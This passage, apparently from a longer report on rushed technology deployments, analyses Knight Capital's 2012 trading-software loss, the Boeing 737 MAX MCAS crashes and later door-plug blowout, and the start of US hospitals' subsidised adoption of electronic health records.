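The SEC did not estimate how much of the loss came from this repair or say when it happened, but trading volume offers a hint. The New York Times article *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No 'Off' Switch* (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, 2012) compared the NYSE's volume that morning with the average of the previous seven days. Volume was 12 percent higher in the first minute, 116 percent higher by the third, and six times the average at its peak at 9:58. That pattern would fit a fault that spread from one server to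 eight, but it would also fit other traders joining in once they saw the activity.

Undoing the installation was no safety margin here, because it returned the servers to a state that nobody had tested for seven years.

### The margins Knight lacked

The cheapest precaution Knight lacked was having a second person check the servers. Suppose checking all eight would have cost $1,000 in staff time. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote prices in the live market. That figure is fairer to use in Hand's rule than the $460 million loss, since Knight may never have imagined losing so much. With a loss of $7.5 million, the check was worth making if it cut the chance of an accident by more than 1 in 7,500. It would also hardly have delayed the launch.

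Knight installed the new code in stages, a standard precaution against this kind of accident. Stages help if each one exposes the software to real use and someone checks the result before continuing. The NYSE's program did not open until August 1, so Knight had no program orders to process during the installation, and a server with the old code would have appeared to work as well as the others. All eight servers first handled these orders at the same time, in the live market.

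Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. This simple check would have exposed the fault once trading began. Knight did limit how far an order's price could be from the market price, but the limit did not apply to orders that arrived before the opening, as the 212 orders had.

The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the router. The unwanted positions eventually reached about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. At the average pace of those 45 minutes, an automatic halt at $2 million would have been triggered after about a second. Even if the fault started slowly, the loss would have been a tiny fraction of the actual loss. Knight knew how to build such a halt, because one of its trading groups already had automatic shutdowns for some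 strategies.

Senior staff noticed the growing account when the market opened, and the NYSE contacted Knight within minutes, but nobody shut the system down. The main monitoring tool raised no alarms, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure telling its technicians when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Traders at other firms told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that they were baffled, since a firm like Knight would normally have a switch to do this.

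The exchange's own safeguards didn't help much. In response to the Flash Crash, regulators had introduced automatic halts for individual stocks when prices moved too far. These halts did not operate in the first 15 minutes of the trading day, and Knight's fault at first affected trading volume more than prices.

### Did the fear of losing orders hurry Knight?

Knight had a commercial reason to care about the new program. According to Fortune's *Why Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes* (2012), about a third of trading in NYSE-listed shares took place off the exchange by 2012, and Knight was one of the main firms that had drawn it away. In the SEC's *Order Granting Approval to Proposed Rule Changes* (2012), the NYSE described its program as a way to compete for small investors' orders. Knight had asked the SEC to consider rejecting the program, arguing that the exchange only wanted market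 share.

The most direct evidence of haste comes from another New York Times article, *Trying to Be Nimble, Knight Capital Stumbles* (2012). People briefed on the matter said Knight had pushed to introduce its system in order to keep its customers. At least two competitors said they had decided not to write new software for the opening day, and a head of trading at another firm called the turnaround from approval to launch "incredibly quick". This evidence is useful but weak, because the sources were all anonymous and spoke after the disaster, and the competitors had an obvious interest in looking prudent.

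WatersTechnology's *Knight Debacle Calls for Regulatory Scrutiny—and Caution* quotes Joyce as saying in 2006 that when a market changes, "things can break your way if you're prepared". The remark suggests he saw an advantage in being ready on the first day, though it is also an argument for preparing properly.

The SEC approved the NYSE's plan on July 3, which left 29 days to prepare. But the NYSE had made the details public the previous October, and Knight's general counsel discussed the proposal with SEC staff in November, according to *Meeting with Representatives of Knight Capital Group, Inc.* (Tinaves, 2011). NYSE officials told Fortune that Knight had successfully tested the exchange's system earlier in the year (*In Knight Capital fiasco, a flurry of rule changes*, 2012). However, the exchange amended its plan twice, and Knight could not be sure that the SEC would approve it. A firm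 might reasonably wait for approval before finishing its code, and then have to rush.

Knight had warned the SEC in 2011 about the program's effect on "trading technology and capacity", in a letter that Themis Trading quoted. The warning concerned the much larger number of possible prices between one dollar and the next, so it did not predict the problem with old code in Knight's router.

Knight would probably have lost little by starting a week or two late. On August 9 the program handled almost 2.7 million shares, according to Financial Advisor's *Bats Plans Retail Stock Program To Rival NYSE Initiative*. That was less than a tenth of one percent of the roughly 4 billion shares a day Knight had averaged in 2011. Investors' prices improved by an average of $0.0016 a share, or about $4,300 in total that day. Knight's managers couldn't have known these figures in July, and they may have feared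 that a customer who wanted the program would take all its orders elsewhere. If they expected a large loss from being late, they were probably making the same mistake as the biologists who overestimated the penalty for being scooped.

The exchange was under pressure as well. Its parent company took in $206 million less from transaction and clearing fees in the first quarter of 2012 than a year earlier, The Trade reported. Fortune counted 35 changes to the NYSE's trading rules so far that year and 93 at its rival Nasdaq, each of which might require trading firms to update their systems. James Angel, a finance professor at Georgetown University, said exchanges usually start a new platform with a few test stocks, while the NYSE made this one available for all stocks at once. Officials replied that they had told firms to use only a few stocks at first. The exchange could have postponed the start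 for everyone, but it had its own reasons not to wait, including competition with the firms that had to meet the deadline.

Knight's rivals do not seem to have had similar trouble, and several trading firms were supplying orders to the program by August 9. This is evidence against blaming the deadline alone, but it is not conclusive, because most firms would get through unharmed even if a rushed deadline gave each one a small chance of disaster.

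Joyce said the NYSE was not at fault. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, attributed Knight's error and two others that year to "basic technology 101 issues", according to *How To Test Your Software To Avoid Technical Glitches* (2013). The dates support her view, because the NYSE's program did not exist when Knight left Power Peg on its servers in 2003 or when it broke Power Peg in 2005. Knight also responded to the loss of October 2011 by fixing only the system that had failed. The SEC made no finding that Knight skipped a check to save time or to beat a rival.

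Competition probably affected when Knight launched, but there is little evidence that it made the launch dangerous, because a firm with the same habits could have triggered the same fault without rushing. The deployment was still premature, because Knight could easily have spent a few minutes on a check that would have been worth the time.

### What changed afterward

Within days, Knight's share price fell from $10.33 to $2.58 and several large customers stopped sending it orders. The NYSE cancelled trades in only six stocks, and the SEC refused to reverse the rest, as WatersTechnology's *SEC Outlines Tech Roundtable Agenda* reported. Six investors rescued Knight with $400 million on August 6. In return they received about 73 percent of the company, according to A-Team Insight's *Knight Under New Ownership Following ‘Algos Gone Wild’ Debacle*. One of them, the trading firm Getco, merged with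 Knight the following July. Joyce left the same week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight brokerage exec leaves a year after trading meltdown* (2013).

Knight's shareholders bore most of the loss, and some of them sued, claiming that the firm had known its controls were deficient. *KCG Pays $13M To End Investors' Suit Over $460M 'Glitch'* (Lipkin, 2015) reported that the merged company agreed to pay $13 million to settle. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the trading while the price moved by over 10 percent. Some outsiders got a worse price as a result and others a better one, so the total harm to them is hard to calculate.

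The merged company told its clients that it had set up a risk center with round-the-clock staff, automated alerts and stronger testing, which are close to the safeguards Knight had lacked.

The law already required much of this before the accident. The SEC's Market Access Rule, adopted in November 2010, six months after the Flash Crash, requires brokers with direct access to the market to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders beyond preset financial limits. The rule began to apply in July 2011, with some parts delayed until November 30 of that year, so by August 2012 Knight should have had the automatic halt that would have saved it.

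Knight had made only a superficial effort to comply with the rule. Its compliance staff listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but didn't ask what would happen if the router itself failed. In March 2012 Joyce certified that Knight had "processes" for complying with the rule, when he should have certified that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was an unintentional drafting error.

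In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty and hire an independent consultant to review its controls. This was the SEC's first enforcement of the rule, according to its announcement (SEC 2013), although exchanges had already brought their own cases. The penalty was less than 3 percent of the trading loss, so any firm that learned from Knight was probably more frightened by the loss.

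A broader rule, Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity (Regulation SCI), followed in November 2014. It sets standards for how exchanges and some other market institutions design, test and monitor their important systems. It doesn't cover brokers in general. While the rule was still a proposal, WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* explained that it would apply to a broker only if the broker ran a sufficiently large trading system of its own. Running an order router, the kind of system that failed at Knight, does not bring a broker under the rule.

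In 2023 the SEC proposed extending Regulation SCI to certain broker-dealers (Stinson, *SEC Withdraws Proposed Rules Affecting Investment Advisors, Funds and Broker-Dealers*). The SEC (2025) withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others, and said that any future action would need a new proposal. The Market Access Rule, which still applies to brokers, partly fills the gap this leaves. WilmerHale pointed out that the SEC had used that rule to criticize Knight for faults like those Regulation SCI addresses, such as installing code carelessly and failing to retest old functions. But brokers still have more freedom than exchanges to decide how to test and install their software.

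Nearly ten years after Knight's error, Citigroup's controls stopped only part of a mistaken order. On May 2, 2022, a trader at the bank's London firm wanted to sell $58 million of shares and mistakenly created an order for $444 billion. The controls blocked $255 billion of it. The remaining $189 billion went to a trading program designed to sell the shares gradually over the day, and it sold $1.4 billion of them on European exchanges before the trader cancelled the order. In 2024 two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, fined the firm a total of £61.6 million.

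Citigroup had protections that Knight lacked. An automatic limit stopped more than half of the order, the program sold slowly, and the trader could cancel what was left. Yet no control rejected the whole order, although it was more than 7,000 times too large. The trader could also dismiss a pop-up warning without reading all the alerts in it. The comparison is imperfect because Citigroup's firm was under British rules and its error began with a typing mistake, not new software. Citigroup's error is also a single case, and orders that a bank's controls block completely seldom make the news.

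## The Boeing 737 MAX and its flight-control software

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia on October 29, 2018 and the other in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Both times a sensor gave false readings, and new software responded by repeatedly pushing the aircraft's nose down. The evidence of competitive pressure is much stronger than in Knight's case, but it mostly concerns the kind of aircraft Boeing built and the training it promised airlines they could skip. It explains less about why the software relied on one sensor when every aircraft carried two.

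### Boeing's answer to Airbus

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives the fullest account of Boeing's decisions. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation. It begins in December 2010, when Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its single-aisle jet with new engines that promised up to 15 percent better fuel efficiency. Boeing's managers were calm at first. James Albaugh, who ran the airliner business, told employees in January 2011 that he didn't think Boeing would put new engines on the 737. He expected the company to build a new small aircraft toward the end of the decade.

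In the spring, according to New York Times reporting that the committee cites, the chief executive of American Airlines called his counterpart at Boeing. American had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, but it was about to order hundreds of jets from Airbus. On July 20 it announced an order for 260 of them, including 130 A320neos. It also committed to buying 100 of the existing 737 model and 100 of a re-engined version that Boeing had not yet formally launched. Boeing launched that version on August 30, with commitments from five airlines for 496 aircraft. Richard Aboulafia, an industry analyst, estimated that a new design would cost around $10 billion and re-engining about $3 billion.

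Airbus had a product that a large customer wanted, and Boeing reversed its own plans within seven months. That doesn't make the new plan reckless, since Airbus had also put new engines on an old design, and engineers know more about the faults of an old airframe than a new one. Boeing also had far longer to prepare than Knight's 29 days. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, approved the MAX in March 2017, five and a half years after Boeing changed its plans.

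Competitive pressure affected the MAX largely through Boeing's promise that pilots of the previous 737 would not need simulator training to fly it. Simulator training is expensive, and Boeing's chief technical pilot warned in 2015 that some customers didn't have enough simulators. An airline that had to retrain its pilots anyway would also have less reason to stay with Boeing. So Boeing made it a design objective that these pilots could qualify for the MAX through computer-based training. In a December 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines, it agreed to cut the price by at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the requirement would have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million on that contract.

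The program was also under schedule pressure. Senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and the head of the program told the committee's staff that it generated excitement and reminded people of the schedule. In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours of regression testing, which checks whether a change to the aircraft's electronics has broken something that used to work. These facts show that managers watched time and money closely, but they don't explain how the new software came to depend on a single sensor.

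### How the software moved the tail

The 737 was designed in the 1960s to sit low, because passengers then often boarded by stairs and ground crews lifted bags by hand. The engines on the previous version cleared the ground by only 17 inches. The MAX's larger engines would not fit in the same place, so Boeing mounted them farther forward and higher, and lengthened the nose gear by about 8 inches.

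The 737 MAX handled differently from earlier 737s at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). If this angle becomes too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. On the MAX, engine thrust at a high angle tended to raise the nose further. In a tight, fast turn that the FAA requires as a test, the control column's resistance also slackened as pilots pulled, when it should have changed smoothly. Boeing tried adding small metal vanes to the wings, which didn't solve the problem, and then chose software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

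MCAS operated when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up:

1. A sensor on one side of the nose measured the angle of attack.
2. If the angle was too high, MCAS turned the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, so that the nose went down.
3. The pilot could turn the stabilizer back with switches on the control wheel.
4. If the sensor still showed a high angle about five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS turned the stabilizer again.

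The last step does no harm when the sensor is accurate, because the reading falls as the nose comes down, but if the sensor is stuck on a high reading, the cycle keeps repeating. A comparison with the second sensor, on the other side of the nose, would have shown that the two disagreed, but MCAS read only one at a time.

Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed turns, and it could move the stabilizer by only about 0.6 degrees. Then engineers found that the aircraft didn't meet the FAA's requirements near a stall at low speed either. On March 30, 2016, the program's two most senior managers approved a version that also worked at low speed. The limit rose to 2.5 degrees, because the stabilizer has to move farther at low speed to have the same effect. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if one or more parts failed.

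Boeing's earlier analysis had classed an unintended activation of MCAS as a "major" hazard, two grades below "catastrophic". Regulators do not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, but they accept a major failure if it happens less than about once in 100,000 flight hours. The "major" grade therefore made relying on one sensor seem acceptable, and it assumed that pilots would act quickly.

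AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* gives the assumed pilot response time as three seconds, and the House committee gives it as four. In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing's documents describe this as a slow case and put the typical time at about four seconds. Still, the company recorded the slow case in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018 and never told the FAA, which had no rule requiring it to.

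Most pilots had never heard of MCAS. About three hours after the managers approved the more powerful version, the chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the crew manual. The official who agreed didn't know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the pilot did. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told Congress that manuals should contain what pilots need to fly the aircraft, without too much detail about its systems. That is a reasonable principle, but the minutes of a 2013 Boeing meeting show that staff were also motivated by a fear that presenting MCAS as a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system.

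### Questions inside Boeing

Before any airline flew the aircraft, Boeing employees asked about the main weaknesses of MCAS. In December 2015, one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. After a test flight in June 2016, another asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was wrong, and a colleague replied, incorrectly, that MCAS would shut down at once. An engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague said it was not, but added that a pilot who fought the system could gradually end up with the stabilizer far out of position.

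Some of these employees were supposed to represent the FAA's interests. The agency can't examine every part of an airliner itself, so it authorizes some of the manufacturer's staff to approve work on its behalf. This arrangement, called delegated certification, is useful because Boeing's engineers know the aircraft better than any official, but they also work for Boeing. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of the authorized employees who responded said they perceived "undue pressure".

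By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX to Boeing. It had originally kept the stabilizer's safety analysis for its own review, but in December it delegated that approval too. The authorized Boeing employees who had doubts about MCAS, or knew about the slow simulator test, did not tell the agency.

Information also failed to reach the people in charge at Boeing. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved the March 2016 redesign. He later told the committee's staff that he had not known that MCAS used a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that a test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond.

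Hindsight can exaggerate the significance of the emails. Most of them contain questions rather than predictions of a crash, and colleagues answered with confidence. But an engineer could have checked the answer about the faulty sensor by feeding a false reading into a simulator. A wrong answer to an easily checked question is stronger evidence against a launch than a vague warning.

Boeing handled another fault worse. In August 2017, three months after the MAX entered service, it told its supplier that an alert meant to show when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the aircraft. Boeing decided to wait until 2020 to fix the software and did not tell airlines or the FAA about the fault until after the first crash. The alert couldn't have stopped MCAS, and the FAA did not consider it necessary for safety, but it might have pointed a crew or a mechanic toward the bad sensor.

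### From the first crash to the second

On October 28, 2018, a mechanic in Bali fitted a refurbished sensor to a MAX belonging to Lion Air, an Indonesian airline. On the next flight, MCAS started pushing the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, told the crew to cut the electric power to the stabilizer, and they landed safely in Jakarta. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention that the crew had cut the power. The next day, a different crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS activated more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the sea 13 minutes after takeoff with 189 people on board.

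On November 6 and 7, Boeing and the FAA issued instructions on how to handle such an event. Neither document named MCAS, and the FAA had deleted a reference to MCAS from its draft. Boeing described the system to airlines on November 10, after some had asked about it.

In December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. It let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A year later, the FAA's head of aviation safety told the committee's staff that he wasn't familiar with the details of the estimate.

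The FAA's estimate of fifteen crashes covered decades of flying, so it was a less obvious reason to ground the aircraft than it sounds. If 3,600 aircraft, about the number on order when the FAA certified the MAX, each flew for 30 years, they would fly 108,000 aircraft-years, with one crash in every 7,200. About 300 aircraft were in service between the estimate and the second crash, and over those three months they flew about 75 aircraft-years. The FAA's estimate therefore implied only about a 1 percent chance of a crash in that time.

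The aircraft's record suggested a far greater danger than the FAA had estimated. Boeing had delivered about 250 aircraft in the 17 months before the first crash. If deliveries were steady, the fleet had flown for fewer than 180 aircraft-years by then. At a rate of one crash in that time, the chance of another within three months was about one in three. One crash is a poor basis for a rate, and the instructions to pilots should have lowered the danger, so the right figure was probably between the FAA's estimate and this one. But the FAA's estimate could be that low only if nearly every crew responded correctly, and the crew in the first crash had not.

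Grounding the fleet would have been expensive. Southwest later reportedly lost $67,000 a day for each grounded aircraft. Cheaper precautions were available, such as naming MCAS in the instructions and having pilots practice the failure in a simulator. In January 2019 Boeing instead asked the FAA to require only printed reading material about MCAS. The FAA replied on March 1 that this might not be enough.

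Nine days later an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after takeoff from Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. MCAS had activated four times. According to Ethiopia's investigators, the crew cut the power to the stabilizer but couldn't move it back by hand. They then restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

### Competition and the other causes

The House committee lists production pressure first among five themes. In *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), its chairman blames a company "under pressure to compete with Airbus and deliver profits for Wall Street". But in their one-sentence summary of the causes of the crashes, the staff cite the engineers' faulty assumptions, the managers' lack of openness and the FAA's weak oversight. They attribute some of those failings to competition. The staff worked for one party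 in Congress, so their emphasis deserves some caution, but they rely heavily on Boeing's documents.

The most telling document concerns an engineer's 2013 proposal to give the MAX a computed estimate of its airspeed, which the aircraft could compare with the measured one, as on Boeing's 787. Managers rejected the idea because of its cost and because it might have led to simulator training. This is close to the best evidence one could hope for, because it shows managers weighing a safeguard against a commercial promise years before launch. But the proposal concerned airspeed, and the committee's findings cite nothing similar for the decision to let MCAS rely on one angle-of-attack sensor.

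Indonesia's investigators spread the blame more widely, listing nine contributing factors in their final report. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) summarizes the report by calling Boeing the catalyst for a disaster that also required other failures. Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019) reports that investigators harshly criticized the design and also blamed Lion Air's maintenance, its pilots and a Florida component supplier. DW's *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (2019) lists poor pilot training as a major contributor.

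Each of these criticisms is partly right. Better maintenance would probably have kept the aircraft on the ground, and the flight from Bali shows that a crew could survive the fault, though that crew needed a third pilot's help. Both Lion Air pilots on the fatal flight had more than 4,000 hours on 737s, so inexperience is not a good explanation. If the outcome depended on pilots recognizing the problem, that was also a reason to tell them about MCAS.

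Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, also treated MCAS as central to the crash and traced the false readings to electrical faults. The American and French accident investigation agencies thought a bird had probably hit the sensor, and they wanted more attention to what the crew did. The dispute matters for judging Boeing's manufacturing and the Ethiopian pilots' actions, but it matters less for judging the design, because birds do hit sensors and engineers have to plan for a sensor that suddenly goes wrong.

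Boeing told the House committee that it had not hidden MCAS and that its employees had repeatedly described it to regulators and customers as new. The committee agrees that Boeing gave the FAA information about the system. An international panel of aviation authorities found that this information reached the agency in fragments, through groups that didn't communicate well, so it was hard for anyone at the FAA to see what the whole system could do. This supports part of Boeing's defense but doesn't explain the 2013 plan to play down the system's novelty.

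MCAS used familiar technology, including sensors, electric motors and a movable tail, and Boeing's earlier version, on a military tanker, had two sensors. On the 737 MAX, Boeing left out this safeguard, which engineers already understood, and relied on a single sensor. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) called this a breach of established engineering principles and of an FAA requirement, although both Boeing and the FAA maintained that the aircraft complied with the rules. The stronger version of MCAS was also immature, because Boeing had neither controlled nor properly studied what it could do at low speed with a faulty sensor.

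The deployment was premature. Repeating the failure analysis would have taken little time in a program that lasted more than five years. In the worst commercial case, it would have led to simulator training and a bill of nearly $400 million from Southwest. By January 2020 the crashes had cost Boeing nearly $19 billion, so avoiding even a 1-in-40 chance of such a loss would have been worth the bill, before counting the lives of passengers. Boeing may not have imagined a loss that large in 2016, but it had good reason to expect that two fatal crashes with the same cause would be ruinously expensive.

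### What changed in the software and the training

China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did on March 13, 2019. Early predictions of a quick software fix proved wrong, and the FAA did not let the plane return to service until November 2020. Boeing (2019) described the main changes to MCAS. The software now compares readings from both angle-of-attack sensors and activates only if they agree, responds only once to a high angle of attack, and never moves the stabilizer so far that pilots can't overcome it with the control column. In January 2020 Boeing also recommended simulator training for MAX pilots, abandoning the promise that they wouldn't need it, which had shaped the program.

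These corrections are lasting and address the fault directly. A false reading from one sensor no longer moves the tail, and pilots who face a different failure know that the system exists.

Boeing's previous aircraft, the 787, had already shown that correcting a design does not necessarily correct the habits that produced it. The FAA grounded the 787 in January 2013 after two battery incidents. American accident investigators criticized the FAA's oversight, Boeing's safety assumptions, and the failure of the agency and Boeing's authorized employees to spot the weakness in the battery's design. The House committee found many of the same problems in the MAX. Boeing was already developing the MAX when the investigators reported in 2014, but there was still time to act on their findings.

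### The certification law and the criminal case

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information, including details of systems that can move the flight controls without a command from the pilot. The FAA must now approve the company employees who certify work on its behalf, and companies face penalties for interfering with them. The agency must also review the assumptions about human behavior behind a critical system before it delegates the system's approval. Had that rule applied in 2016, the FAA would have had to review Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond within a few seconds.

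Congress relaxed one part of the law under commercial pressure. The 737 is Boeing's only airliner without a modern crew-alerting system, which helps pilots decide which of several warnings to deal with first. The law barred the FAA from certifying aircraft without one after December 2022. Boeing had not finished certifying the smallest and largest versions of the MAX, the Max 7 and Max 10, and Congress voted to exempt them a few days before the deadline. In return, Congress required other improvements across the MAX fleet, including a third source of angle-of-attack data. Boeing argued, reasonably, that pilots who move between versions of an aircraft with different alerts might make mistakes. But the exemption also preserved the similarity between versions that airlines had wanted from the start.

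The FAA has also resumed some delegation to Boeing. After the crashes, the agency took over the final inspection and certification of each new MAX. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume this work for some aircraft, with the two alternating weeks. This is a cautious way to restore trust, and it shows that regulators can reverse a correction without changing any law.

The criminal case did less to change how Boeing builds aircraft. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged the company with conspiracy to defraud the FAA over MCAS, but agreed to defer the prosecution. Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including a $243.6 million fine and $500 million for the victims' relatives. Most of the rest went to airlines. A jury acquitted Boeing's former chief technical pilot in 2022, and no court has convicted anyone at Boeing over the crashes.

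In May 2024 prosecutors said that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate program to prevent fraud. The company agreed to plead guilty, but a federal judge rejected the deal that December. The Justice Department then dropped the prosecution in return for further payments and spending on safety. The same judge dismissed the case in November 2025, although he doubted that this served the public interest. The money compensated some people and punished the company a little, but compensation and punishment do not themselves correct what went wrong, and outsiders cannot easily judge the compliance program Boeing promised.

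### The factory and the door plug

None of these measures directly addressed how Boeing assembled its aircraft. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 plant in Renton, Washington, wrote to the head of the 737 program that schedule pressure was harming quality. By Pierson's account, he said when they met that the military would temporarily stop production over such problems, and his superior replied that the military was "not a profit-making organization". Boeing kept increasing production. The problems Pierson described do not explain the design of MCAS, but the next accident closely matched his warning.

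On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 at almost 15,000 feet, shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, fills an opening that some airlines use for an extra exit. Eight people had minor injuries. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that workers in Renton had opened the plug to repair some rivets and closed it without the four bolts that hold it in place. Nobody had recorded that the plug was opened, so no inspector knew to check it.

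In June 2025 the board gave the probable cause as Boeing's failure to provide the training, guidance and oversight that workers needed to follow the procedure for removing parts. It also faulted the FAA's oversight. The accident involved missing bolts rather than immature technology, and the board didn't blame competition with Airbus. But as with MCAS, Boeing left out a check that it knew how to perform. The accident is also evidence that the 2020 reforms had not yet taken effect in the factory.

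The FAA responded by capping MAX production at 38 a month in January 2024 and refusing to raise the limit until it was satisfied with quality. The cap worked better than a fine in one respect, because Boeing couldn't make more money from its most popular aircraft until quality improved. The FAA raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. According to Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX*, a lag in wing production has since delayed the company's effort to build a steady 47 a month.

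By late 2026 Boeing was expanding again. The FAA had added the 737 to the production certificate for Boeing's factory in Everett, Washington, but the company still had to complete an audit before it could deliver aircraft from the new line (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*). In December Canada's regulator expected to approve the Max 10 within weeks (Johnsson and Slutsken, 2026, *Canada closes in on final approvals for first Boeing 737 Max 10*). Boeing was also days away from delivering the first Max 7 to Southwest (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026, *Boeing days away from first 737 Max 7 delivery to Southwest*). The long wait for both versions suggests that regulators were no longer deferring to Boeing's schedule when judging whether an aircraft was ready.

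The hardest test of the factory's improvement will be Boeing's planned increase in production. CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027* gives the company's next target, the rate it reached in mid-2018, around the time Pierson asked it to slow down.

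## Electronic health records in American hospitals after 2009

Boeing hurried because its customers wanted a rival's product. American hospitals, by contrast, bought electronic records mainly because the federal government paid them to do so by certain dates, and later paid less to those that had not. Competition had more influence on the software companies, which raced to get their products certified and sold while the federal payments lasted. The harm is much harder to count than deaths in a plane crash because it consists of wrong doses, late drugs and overlooked test results across thousands of hospitals, and the same software also prevents many such errors.

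### What the software does

An electronic health record replaces a patient's paper chart. It holds diagnoses, medicines, allergies, test results and notes from doctors and nurses, and staff can read it from any computer in the hospital. An ordering system, usually part of the record, lets a doctor request a drug, a blood test or a scan on a screen. The request goes straight to the pharmacy or laboratory, so nobody has to decipher handwriting. The software can also check a new prescription against the patient's allergies and other drugs, and warn the doctor if the combination looks dangerous.

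Small details in the design of a record system can cause mistakes. The Institute of Medicine's *Health IT and Patient Safety* (2012) gives the example of Coumadin, a blood thinner whose dose in hospital may change from day to day. If "5 mg of Coumadin daily" is at the top of a long menu and "5 mg of Coumadin today" is at the bottom, a doctor in a hurry may pick the first. The patient then keeps getting a dose that the doctor meant for one day.

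### A subsidy with deadlines

Congress passed the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act in February 2009, as part of an economic stimulus package after the financial crisis. The act offered payments to hospitals and doctors that showed "meaningful use" of federally certified software, which included sending prescriptions to pharmacies electronically. The requirements became stricter in stages. Payments began in 2011, and from 2015 Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, paid less to hospitals and doctors that missed the targets. A physician could receive nearly $64,000, according to *Death by a thousand clicks*, a Kaiser Health News and Fortune investigation published by MDedge. The Pew Charitable Trusts, a research charity, put total payments at more than $37 billion.

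The law's economic purpose favored speed. Farzad Mostashari, who later led the federal office in charge of health records, told reporters that the ideal was a useful national system in which hospitals could exchange records, but that this was "utterly infeasible to get to in a short time frame".

Adoption rose very fast. The usual figures come from the federal Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC). Its *National Trends in Hospital and Physician Adoption of Electronic Health Records* (2026) shows the share of hospitals with electronic records rising from 9 percent in 2008 to 44 percent in 2012 and over 99 percent in 2024. Among physicians with their own offices, the share rose from 17 to 91 percent. The 9 percent figure slightly exaggerates the change because it counts only hospitals whose systems had ten functions, including doctors' notes and nurses'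 assessments, and many other hospitals already had some of these. ONC later switched to counting certified systems, which helped push the hospital total in an earlier edition of its figures from 59 percent in 2013 to 97 percent in 2014.

Some hospitals were ineligible for the subsidy, which makes it possible to estimate its effect. Julia Adler-Milstein and a colleague compared 4,268 eligible hospitals with 851 ineligible ones, as reported in the University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017). The share of eligible hospitals adopting a system each year rose from 3.2 percent before the subsidy to 14.2 percent afterward, while the share of ineligible hospitals rose from 0.1 to 3.3 percent. If the eligible hospitals had followed the same trend, their rate would have risen by about 3 points instead of 11, so the subsidy's estimated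 effect is the remaining 8 points a year.

The comparison is rough, because the subsidy went to acute care hospitals and the ineligible hospitals were of other kinds. But it makes it unlikely that competition between hospitals was the main cause. Competitive pressure could account for at most those 3 points, unless it affected only the hospitals that were also getting the subsidy.

### Vendors in a hurry

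The subsidy gave software vendors a large opportunity with a time limit. Their industry was worth $2 billion when the government announced spending many times that amount, and customers qualified for payment only if they used certified software. This put vendors under competitive pressure to certify early, since those that certified late could expect to lose sales to those that already had.

Rusty Frantz, who became chief executive of the vendor NextGen in 2015, told Kaiser Health News and Fortune that the industry saw a check "dangling" in front of it and ticked the boxes needed to get it. He said hospitals and doctors had installed software in a way that served the stimulus rather than patient care, and that NextGen was "complicit". An Ohio hospital sued the company in 2013, alleging hundreds of problems with software it had installed two years earlier. Frantz worked elsewhere during the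 rush, so his account is second-hand. He also had an interest in the matter and mostly blamed the government, but his admission that NextGen was partly at fault makes the account more believable.

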